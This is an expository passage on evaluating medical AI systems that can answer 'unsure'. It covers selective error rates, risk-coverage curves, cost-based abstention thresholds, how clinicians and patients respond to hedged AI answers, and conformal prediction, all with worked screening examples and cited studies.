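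| | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 8 missed cases | 12 |
| Without the condition | 65 false alarms | 115 |
| Total | 73 | 127 |

A misclassifies 10.5% of people, so abstaining on 200 people at random would have removed about 21 errors, and rarely more than 30. B's 200 abstentions removed 73 errors, so they were clearly selective. They also removed 127 correct labels, or 1.7 for every error avoided.

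However, the comparison with 21 makes B look better than it is. Because the condition is rare, most of A's errors are false alarms. Of its 135 yes labels, 95 are wrong, compared with only 10 of its 865 no labels. Any system that abstains mainly in place of a yes will therefore remove many errors, even if it can't tell a correct yes from a wrong one.

A system that gave A's answers but replaced every yes with "unsure" would have a coverage of 86.5% and a selective error rate of 1.2%, both better than B's, but it would never identify anyone with the condition.

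A fairer test compares B with random abstention applied separately to A's yes labels and no labels. B withheld 77 of the yes labels and 123 of the no labels. Withholding the same numbers at random would have removed about 56 errors, nearly all of them false alarms, while B removed 73. B's advantage is greatest for missed cases, the errors that matter most. It withheld 8 of A's 10 missed cases, whereas random abstention would have withheld one or two.

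A model can also abstain at a sensible rate without choosing the right cases. In a test on mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and was able to solve 81.8%, so its overall rate was almost exactly right. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, whereas attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time.

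### Risk-coverage curves

So far B has had one fixed abstention rate. If a system reports a confidence for every patient, the hospital can choose the rate by setting a threshold and withholding labels whose confidence falls below it. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage as the threshold changes.

Tang and Chen note in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) that a model is useful for choosing which cases to re-examine only if it becomes less confident when it is wrong. Two equally accurate models can therefore have very different curves.

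Suppose B reports a confidence for each of the 1,000 people, including those it would otherwise leave unlabeled. The hospital ranks the people by B's confidence, from highest to lowest, and counts the errors.

| People labelled, most confident first | Wrong labels | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 600 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 800 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |

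If B's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the rate would stay near 10.5% at every level of coverage. If B were more confident when wrong, the rate would rise as coverage fell, and abstaining would leave a less accurate set of labels.

The area under the curve is the average selective error rate over all levels of coverage. Averaging the five rates in the table gives roughly 3.7%. On the same five points, random abstention would give 10.5%, and a perfect ranking, with all 105 errors at the bottom, would give 2.1%.

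The area has two weaknesses. It depends on ordinary accuracy as well as good abstention, so a model that is rarely wrong can have a small area even if its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. It also gives equal weight to coverage levels that no hospital would accept, such as labelling only 200 of 1,000 people. For a hospital that can follow up 20% of its patients, the error rate at 80% coverage is a more useful measure.

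A hospital should also compare two systems at the same coverage. A's selective error rate of 10.5% includes the people who were hardest for B to diagnose, and B's 4.0% excludes them. If A could report its confidence, the hospital could withhold A's 200 least certain labels and count the errors among the other 800. If 25 of those were wrong, A would be the better system at that coverage, although the published rates would still be 10.5% and 4.0%.

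The same problem affects comparisons of commercial models. In the test of factual questions by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but it left a third of the questions unanswered. Of the answers they gave, about 45% and 47% were wrong, which is nearly the same rate. GPT-5 might have done better than Claude if it had also skipped the third of the questions it was least sure of.

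A chatbot that answers only yes, no or "unsure" has one error rate at one level of coverage, the share of cases it answers, rather than a curve. To compare it with a system that reports confidence, a researcher can adjust that system's threshold until the two have the same coverage. If neither system reports confidence, the researcher can use token probabilities or agreement between repeated runs instead. If those aren't available either, the researcher can require both systems to answer yes or no in every case and compare their answers.

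### Uneven abstention

B's overall abstention rate is 20%, close to its 19% rate among healthy people, because healthy people make up 95% of the total. B abstains on 40% of people with the condition, which a report giving only the overall rate would hide.

This imbalance isn't necessarily a fault. Sick people may be harder to classify, and physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* also abstained more on harder questions. The imbalance also makes B's "unsure" informative. Of the 200 people who get that answer, 20 (10%) have the condition, compared with 5% of everyone screened, so an "unsure" from B is a reason to follow someone up.

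In the bladder cancer study, by contrast, patients with an inconclusive scan were less likely to have cancer. Only 9% of them had it, compared with 20% of all patients. A doctor can't know whether an "unsure" answer makes a condition more or less likely unless the researchers report these answers separately for people with and without the condition.

Abstention rates can also differ between groups of patients. *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* reports that doctors' ability to read sections of the heart's arteries on a scan varied with calcium deposits, heart rate and the width of the artery. A study that dropped the unreadable sections would mostly describe patients whose arteries are easier to read. A language model might likewise abstain more on patients with short records or unusual symptoms. A hospital can check the model's abstention rates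 by age, sex and length of record from the first day of use, because this doesn't require knowing who is sick.

Models can also fail to abstain where a condition is rare. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested this with models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The models were neural networks trained on patients' measurements, chest X-rays or both, rather than language models. For MedFuse, which combines the two kinds of data, the mean calibration error was 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but 8.9 points among patients without the condition in question and 49.2 among those with it.

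Part of that gap arises because the disease is rare. In the screening example, a program that gave all 1,000 people a 5% probability of disease would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet it would be wrong about all 50 sick people while 95% confident in a "no" for each. Its error would be 95 points among the sick and 5 among the healthy. MedFuse shows nearly this pattern for a rare group of upper respiratory diseases, with errors of 92 points among the sick and 6 among the healthy, but an overall error below 1.

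A large calibration error among sick patients therefore doesn't prove that a model's probabilities are wrong, but it does show a limit of abstaining by confidence. When a condition is rare, a model can be as confident in a "no" for the patients it misses as for everyone else, so a confidence threshold won't make it abstain on them.

Lechuga López and colleagues also measured how well the models performed when they withheld their least certain predictions. MedFuse's AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without it was 0.739 when it kept every prediction. Useful abstention should have raised this figure, but the average across abstention thresholds was 0.705. Abstaining gave worse results for conditions with higher calibration error among the patients who had them. Two other models that combined measurements and X-rays showed the same pattern.

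Some of this decline probably reflects a changing mix of patients. The strictest thresholds left very uneven numbers of patients with and without a condition, which makes the AUROC unstable. The study also used only one intensive-care dataset.

Using temperature scaling to improve MedFuse's calibration left the average at 0.705. This is expected, because temperature scaling raises or lowers the confidence of all predictions without changing their order, so the model withholds the same ones first. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, though the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. This weighting also more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.9 points, so a hospital choosing between the two versions by overall calibration would have picked the one that abstained worse.

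### Figures to report

In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to define the result categories, explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and tabulate the system's results against the reference standard. For a model that can answer "unsure", this table has the three answers and two true states shown above.

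The checklist lets researchers choose the convention and doesn't explicitly require them to report coverage or the selective error rate. They could follow it while dropping every "unsure" answer, disclosing that they did so, and reporting a sensitivity of 93% in the abstract. Readers could calculate the other figures only if the table gives the counts for all three answers.

The checklist also includes confidence intervals, which matter a lot when few people are sick. B's sensitivity of 93% is based on 30 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%. A's sensitivity of 80% has an interval of about 67% to 89%, so a screening test of 1,000 people is too small to measure the difference well. If a study uses several versions of each patient's record, the intervals also have to account for the versions not being independent. Yang and Wu did this by resampling whole patients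 instead of single records.

The table below gives a minimum set of figures for the two systems, assuming the hospital plans to refer everyone who gets an "unsure". A real report would add the intervals, the number of invalid replies, coverage by patient group, and the exact model, prompt and test date.

| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition: yes / no / unsure | 40 / 10 / 0 | 28 / 2 / 20 |
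| Without the condition: yes / no / unsure | 95 / 855 / 0 | 30 / 740 / 180 |
| Coverage: overall / with / without the condition | 100% / 100% / 100% | 80% / 60% / 81% |
| Selective error rate | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Errors among all patients | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, "unsure" dropped | 80%, 90% | 93%, 96% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, "unsure" as a referral | 80%, 90% | 96%, 78% |
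| Wrong / correct labels removed by abstaining | 0 / 0 | 73 / 127 |
| Selective error rate at 80% coverage | unknown | 4.0% |

A's last entry is unknown because A's labels came without confidence scores. Without them, the hospital can't tell whether A would do as well as B if A also left 200 people unlabelled.

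## Weighing an “unsure” answer against a wrong label

System B makes fewer errors than System A, but it leaves 200 of the 1,000 people without a label. Which system is better depends on how much harm each outcome does. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and an "unsure" to another blood test. Once a hospital puts numbers on these harms, it can calculate when a model should abstain and which system does less harm. The result depends heavily on what patients and doctors do after they read "unsure", and experiments suggest that they often don't do what the calculation assumes.

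### Two cut-offs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a machine that may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, which aims to minimise expected loss. If every error carries the same loss, the machine should reject a pattern whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. A missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so a yes-or-no diagnosis needs a separate cut-off for each label.

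Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and U the cost of an "unsure". Correct labels cost nothing. A yes then costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it is wrong only if the patient is healthy. A no costs p × M on average, and an "unsure" always costs U. A yes is cheaper than an "unsure" if (1 − p) × F < U, and a no is cheaper if p × M < U. Solving each for p gives the rule:

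answer yes if p > 1 − U/F

answer no if p < U/M

answer "unsure" if p lies in between

Suppose the penalty is 50 for a miss, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for an "unsure" answer. Only the ratios between these penalties matter. The model should answer yes if its estimated probability of disease is above 1 − 1/4, or 75%, no if it is below 1/50, or 2%, and "unsure" in between.

| Probability of disease | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Cost of "unsure" | Best answer |
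|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 5% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1 | Unsure |
| 30% | 2.8 | 15 | 1 | Unsure |
| 80% | 0.8 | 40 | 1 | Yes |

If the probability that a patient has the condition is 5%, a "no" would be right 19 times out of 20, but one missed case counts as much as 50 "unsure" answers. The benchmark penalties for guessing work the same way, except that they penalize missed cases and false alarms equally.

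Abstaining makes sense only if it is cheap enough. As U rises, the two cut-offs move towards each other. They are 50% and 4% when an "unsure" costs 2, and 25% and 6% when it costs 3. They meet when

U = (M × F)/(M + F)

which is 200/54, or about 3.7, in the example. At that cost or above, the model should never abstain. It should answer yes if the probability of disease is above 7.4% and no if it is below. When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, an "unsure" has to cost less than half as much as an error to be worth giving.

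This limit matters in screening, where a yes often leads to another test instead of treatment. If the hospital orders the same blood test after a yes as after an "unsure", a false alarm is no worse than an "unsure", and abstaining has no benefit. Abstaining helps only if a yes would be worse for a healthy person than an "unsure", for example by leading to a biopsy or weeks of fear.

Prevalence determines the best answer when the model has no evidence about the patient. With these penalties, the model should answer no if 1% of the population has the condition and "unsure" if 5% has it. Raising a patient's probability from 5% to the 75% needed for a yes takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 57.

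### What the two systems cost

Applying the same costs to the hospital's two systems gives a clear winner.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 × 50 = 500 | 2 × 50 = 100 |
| False alarms | 95 × 4 = 380 | 30 × 4 = 120 |
| "Unsure" answers | 0 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Total | 880 | 420 |

B's wrong labels carry a total penalty of 220, which is 660 less than A's total penalty. B abstained 200 times, so A and B break even when each "unsure" answer carries a penalty of 3.3.

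But neither system follows the rule. Only 30% of A's yes labels and 48% of B's are right, so patients labelled yes are on average well below the 75% cut-off. If the hospital treated every yes from either system as an "unsure", A's total would fall from 880 to 635 and B's from 420 to 358. Some patients may be above 75%, and the hospital should keep the yes for any it can identify.

A system that never answers yes is still useful here because it rules people out, which is the valuable part of the task. The result also relies on the generous assumption that a check costing 1 finds every sick person. Under that assumption, checking all 1,000 people without any AI would cost 1,000, only slightly more than using System A.

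### When nobody follows up

The comparison changes if "unsure" doesn't lead to a check. B's 20 unlabelled sick people then count as missed cases, so it has 22 misses. The 200 checks no longer add to B's total, but that total is now 22 × 50 + 30 × 4 = 1,220, above A's 880.

Most health services would fall somewhere between these extremes. If a share s of the people with an "unsure" get the check, and sick and healthy people are equally likely to get it, B costs

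1,220 − 800 × s

B is cheaper than A only if more than 42.5% of them are checked. A hospital that books the appointment itself could easily exceed that rate, but a chatbot that only suggests one might not.

Incomplete follow-up also changes when the model should abstain. The lower cut-off stays at 2%, because an "unsure" that nobody follows up does the same harm as a no. The upper one becomes

(F − s × U)/(F + (1 − s) × M)

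If everyone who gets an "unsure" has the follow-up check, the threshold for answering yes is 75%. It drops to 34% if one person in ten misses the check, and to 12% if half do. So if a yes reliably makes people act and an "unsure" doesn't, a chatbot should answer yes at much lower probabilities than a hospital system would.

### What patients do with firm and hedged answers

Experiments with members of the public show how much people act on a label and how much a hedge reduces that effect. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced that July. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong, and for some participants they added a hedge to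 half of the answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Firm answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half hedged, "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half hedged, "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedge brought accuracy almost back to the level of people who had no AI. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a firm one. The hedges helped because they made people rely less on a source that was wrong half the time. With a model that is right nine times in ten, random hedges could instead make people less accurate.

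Hedged labels still influenced participants, who agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. People without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, so hedged answers raised agreement by about 15 percentage points and firm ones by about 22. A hospital should therefore rate the harm of a wrong "probably yes" as closer to that of a false alarm than to that of an "unsure".

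People also did less of their own research when they had the AI's answers. About 93% of participants without AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw only firm answers. In the group with first-person hedges, people searched after 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This group was less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording.

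*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a much stronger effect of wording. People relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues may have found a weaker effect because their participants saw a full explanation with links after the hedge, which could have restored their trust. If so, a hedge at the start of a long, fluent reply will reduce reliance less than the same hedge on its own.

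People have difficulty recognising poor medical answers when nothing warns them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected questions that patients had sent to doctors online and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 people judged a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors'.

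The "low accuracy" answers include some that one physician called accurate and three rated "maybe", so some may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that patients will discount a wrong label on their own.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios as if they were at home. Between August and October 2024, participants talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any method they liked. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose an action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

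When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than these people at naming conditions and about equally good at choosing an action. In a summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming the condition but not for deciding what to do.

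Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Models suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but at least half of those suggestions did not appear in the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were right, only slightly more than for the models' suggestions.

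A list of possible conditions works much like a hedge, because it leaves the choice to the reader, and the participants chose poorly. The trial did not compare firm with hedged wording, so it doesn't show that a single firm answer would have helped, though one participant explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, which is the more harmful mistake under the example's assumptions.

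### How doctors respond

A firm label sways doctors even though they have the training to question it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the figures show how strong the effect can be but don't measure how often it occurs in a clinic.

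In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a system that uses the open model Llama-4 Scout to answer dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing the system's. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

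The value of that exchange depends on how harmful each type of error is. If all errors are equally bad, the 110 corrections far outweigh the 23 new mistakes. But if every correction were an avoided false alarm and every new mistake a miss, the example penalties of 4 per false alarm and 50 per miss would give the opposite result, since the corrections would remove 440 and the new mistakes would add 1,150. The researchers did not sort the errors this way, and most of their questions had more than two possible answers, but the example shows that higher accuracy alone does not establish a benefit.

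The physicians also rated whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. When the physicians had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Apparent evidence had an effect similar to that of confident wording. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may simply have been harder to recognise as wrong.

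An explicit abstention can cause a different problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gives further results from the experiment with 259 clinicians mentioned in the previous section. The AI was a classifier built for the task, not a language model. For each of three causes of breathing failure, it showed either a prediction or the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could make the AI withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. The table covers the decisions for which they judged the AI's predictions potentially harmful.

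| | Sick patients left untreated | Healthy patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with the message | 42% | 41% |

"Sick" and "healthy" refer to the particular condition. The message prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had confirmed that it did not mean this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions.

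These results let us estimate how much B's total depends on the assumption that follow-up finds everyone. If doctors missed 42% of the 20 sick people whom B left unlabelled, B's total would rise from 420 to 840, before adding any false alarms. At 31%, the rate without AI, it would be 730. A hospital's usual follow-up would probably miss fewer, because the experiment used difficult decisions and gave doctors no further test to order.

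Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used one before, the share of sick patients left untreated was 2 percentage points higher after the message than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Training doesn't always help. Tang and Chen cite a 2026 trial in which flawed AI output made physicians less accurate even though they had taken a course in AI literacy.

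Trials of doctors working with language models have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Working with a doctor did not make the AI reliably better than it was alone in either trial, so a hospital can't count on doctors to catch the model's errors.

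*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares notes from real consultations by doctors who had received a chatbot's output with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Costs that differ between patients

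An obvious objection to the calculation is that nobody knows the right penalties. A biopsy may seriously endanger a frail patient, which could raise the penalty for a false alarm from 4 to 20 and the cut-off for a yes from 75% to 95%. For someone who lives hours from the clinic, the penalty for an "unsure" might be 3, so the model should answer yes above 25% and no below 6%. The penalties may also differ between health systems, since a scan that takes a day to arrange in one country may take months in another.

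For an individual patient, the best reply is to report the probability and let the doctor and patient apply their own cut-offs. A hospital choosing between systems still needs a common measure, and it can test whether its choice changes over a reasonable range of costs. Medical statisticians do this with net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from the number of sick people found, after converting them to the same scale:

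net benefit = sick people found − false alarms × F/M

They usually divide the result by the number of people tested. For System A, this gives 40 − 95 × 4/50, or 32.4 per 1,000 people. A therefore does as much good as a test that finds 32.4 sick people and raises no false alarms. The usual formula doesn't account for "unsure" answers, but it can if we subtract U/M for each abstention that leads to a check. B then scores 48 − 30 × 4/50 − 200 × 1/50, or 41.6.

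The table varies how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A check is always a quarter as bad as a false alarm.

| One miss is as bad as | A | B, all "unsure" checked | B, none checked | Check all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 21.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 12.5 false alarms | 32.4 | 41.6 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| 25 false alarms | 36.2 | 44.8 | 26.8 | 40.0 |
| 100 false alarms | 39.1 | 47.2 | 27.7 | 47.5 |

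With full follow-up, B beats A in every row, so people who disagree about how bad a miss is can still agree on B. Without follow-up, A is better when a miss is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. In the last row, a miss is so harmful that checking everyone is slightly better than using either system. For this hospital, then, finding out how many people get the check is more useful than settling exactly how bad a miss is.

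The result for the price of a check is less general. B remains better than A as long as

U < 0.04 × M + 0.325 × F

With the original costs for a miss and a false alarm, this again gives a break-even cost of 3.3. A check that involves a long wait or an invasive procedure could have a higher cost.

### Limited capacity for referrals

A clinic may also be unable to check every patient the model marks "unsure". If the clinic can see only 100 of B's 200 "unsure" patients and picks them at random, B costs 820, which is hardly better than A.

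The hospital can do better by choosing the patients for whom a check saves the most. That saving is the cost of the better of the two labels minus the cost of the check. For a patient with a 50% probability of disease, the better label is yes, at a cost of 2, so the check saves 1. At 10%, the better label is still yes, but it costs 3.6, so the check saves 2.6. The saving is greatest at 7.4%, where the two cut-offs would meet. When appointments are running out, patients with a probability near 50% should therefore get a yes rather than a check.

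Chatbots currently do little to limit referrals. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 881 (97%) advised consulting a medical professional, in some cases only if the symptoms got worse. Two human raters had judged that a third of the questions described problems suitable for self-care or a later appointment. At least 91% of the replies about these milder problems must have mentioned seeing a professional, because only 27 replies in the whole study did not.

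The fall in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured is consistent with this, because a model can tell someone to see a doctor without stating that it isn't a doctor. The models did give more urgent advice for more urgent problems. But when nearly every reply mentions a doctor, that mention alone can't help a patient decide whether to book an appointment.

Such advice could overload clinics only if people follow it. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that using a chatbot made people judge their scenario more urgent than the control group did. They still recommend monitoring the effect on health services as more people use chatbots.

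### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the model's estimate of p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. The same reasoning applies to the rule for unequal costs, which already has two cut-offs. If the errors in a model's probabilities differ between its yes and no answers, the hospital has to adjust each cut-off separately.

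The 2% cut-off is especially sensitive to errors in the reported probability. If a model reports a 1% probability for patients whose true risk is 5%, it will answer no to all of them, at an average cost of 2.5 instead of 1 for an "unsure". Reporting too high a probability makes a model abstain too much. In the wrist X-ray study, the confidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically reported with a no implied a 5% probability of a fracture, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's implied 10%. With the example costs, almost every no from either model should therefore have been an "unsure". If token probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, the model would hardly ever abstain.

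A hospital can group past patients by the probability the model gave them, calculate the share of each group that had the condition, and compare those shares, rather than the model's probabilities, with the cut-offs. Like the correction of MedJev's death risks, this works only if the model ranks patients reasonably well.

Confirming a low risk also takes many patients. If the true risk in a group were 2%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no cases among 150 patients. The hospital would need about 150 patients who were given a "no", with no missed cases, before it could be reasonably sure that the risk was below the cut-off. System B passes this kind of test, with 2 missed cases among 742 people. A model tested on a few dozen healthy patients can't pass it, however confident its answers are.

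## Ways to make a model abstain in the right cases

A hospital that has worked out its cut-offs still needs a confidence score to compare with them. The simplest score is a number the chatbot types after its answer. Other methods need token probabilities or past patients with known diagnoses, and some use a different program to decide whether to abstain.

### A rule in the prompt

The doctor can tell the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and to answer "unsure" if the number is below 80. This works with any chatbot. Letting a program compare the number with 80 is safer, because models often answer even when their stated confidence implies that they should abstain. *Value of Information* (2026) contains a suitable prompt for this, in which the model is told to give a final diagnosis "even if uncertain" and a confidence from 1 to 100, where 81 to 100 means very strong evidence.

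*KNOWGUARD* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for GPT-4 to decide, in simulated consultations, whether to ask another question or give its diagnosis. When GPT-4 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it stopped after 2.2 rounds on average and was right in 58% of cases. When the prompt described each level of confidence in words, it stopped after 5.0 rounds on average and was right in 64%.

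A rule to abstain when the model gives its diagnosis a low rating fails if the model rates nearly every diagnosis highly. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models gave their leading diagnosis a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 95.9% to 99.3% of conversations. Abstaining below 4 would have affected at most about 4% of conversations.

### A cut-off on probability or agreement

Token probabilities gave a more useful signal in the same experiment. For six open models, the researchers calculated the probability of each possible diagnosis before the model wrote anything, because written reasoning can produce near-certainty. When the patient asked only neutral follow-up questions, the models later dropped 12.9% of their least certain diagnoses and 2.0% of their most certain ones. This shows that the probability predicts whether the model will keep a diagnosis, though not whether the diagnosis is right.

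To turn such a signal into a rule, the hospital runs the model on past patients with known diagnoses and chooses cut-offs that give an acceptable balance of errors and abstentions. It then fixes the cut-offs, the prompt and the model version, and measures the errors on a second group of patients. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs one cut-off for each label because of the costs described in the previous section.

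The second group is needed because a cut-off usually performs better on the patients used to choose it than on other patients, so the earlier result for GPT-4o's token-probability cut-off may be too favourable. The group also has to be large, because confirming a low error rate takes many patients.

Checking agreement between repeated answers does not require token probabilities, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time. It is also a coarse measure. Ten runs can only produce a yes share in multiples of 10%, so they cannot separate a patient with a 1% risk from one with a 5% risk.

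### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the cut-off from a target chosen in advance. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it returns a set of labels, which can be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}, and {yes, no} means "unsure". For example, a hospital could use 1,000 past patients with known diagnoses to calculate a cut-off at which the set should contain the right label 90% of the time.

1. For each past patient, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct label from 1. A sick patient whose "yes" had a probability of 30% gets a score of 0.7.
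2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 901st as the cut-off. The position is 0.9 × (1,000 + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, it calculates the same score for "yes" and for "no", and keeps each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 30% to stay in the set. A patient with a 90% probability of disease gets {yes}, one with 20% gets {no}, and one with 60% gets both. If the cut-off is below 0.5, some patients get an empty set because neither label is probable enough. These patients also need review.

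Machcha and colleagues used this score on examination questions and set aside 30% of each dataset to calculate the cut-off. They could not include OpenAI's reasoning models in their test of reasoning because the company does not release those models' token probabilities. Testoni and Calixto built their sets from repeated answers instead. For the same 90% target, their cut-offs were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80 for three 70-billion-parameter models, so a hospital that changes models has to recalculate the cut-off.

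The 90% is how often the set contains the right label. Papers on the method call this "coverage", but this section calls it the "inclusion rate" to distinguish it from the share of patients who get a label. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so a system could reach a 100% inclusion rate by answering "unsure" for every patient.

Single labels can therefore often be wrong even when the inclusion rate is high. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) tested the method on electrical recordings from the uterus, without a language model. The inclusion rate was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both labels and so could not miss the correct one. If the rate was exactly 90%, the errors made up 10% of all cases and all fell among the 27.3% that got a single label, so about 37% of the single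 labels were wrong.

Some newer methods directly control the selective error rate, which is the share of the model's given answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that limits this rate and gives either one answer or none. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is more useful, since a user can already see whether the model has answered.

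### When the guarantee leaves out the sick

A guarantee over all patients is an average weighted by prevalence:

overall inclusion = prevalence × inclusion among the sick + (1 − prevalence) × inclusion among the well

If 5% of people have the disease, a system whose sets contain the right label for every well person but for no sick person has an inclusion rate of 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1, or 95%. It meets the 90% target even though it misses everyone with the disease.

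Less extreme cases are also harmful. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), which concerns the classification of molecules, points out that when one class is three times as common as the other, a rise of one percentage point in the common class's inclusion offsets a fall of three points in the rare one's. At 5% prevalence the ratio is 19 to 1, so if inclusion among the well rises from 90% to 94%, inclusion among the sick can fall to 14% while the overall figure stays at 90%.

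This happens in practice when a model gives most sick patients a low probability of disease. These patients' scores are high, but there are too few of them to move the cut-off. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested 315 combinations of model and dataset with a 90% target, and average inclusion in the rarer class was 30.5%. The gap is smaller in some medical data. For pneumonia images, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90% inclusion overall, with 84% in one class and 92% in the other.

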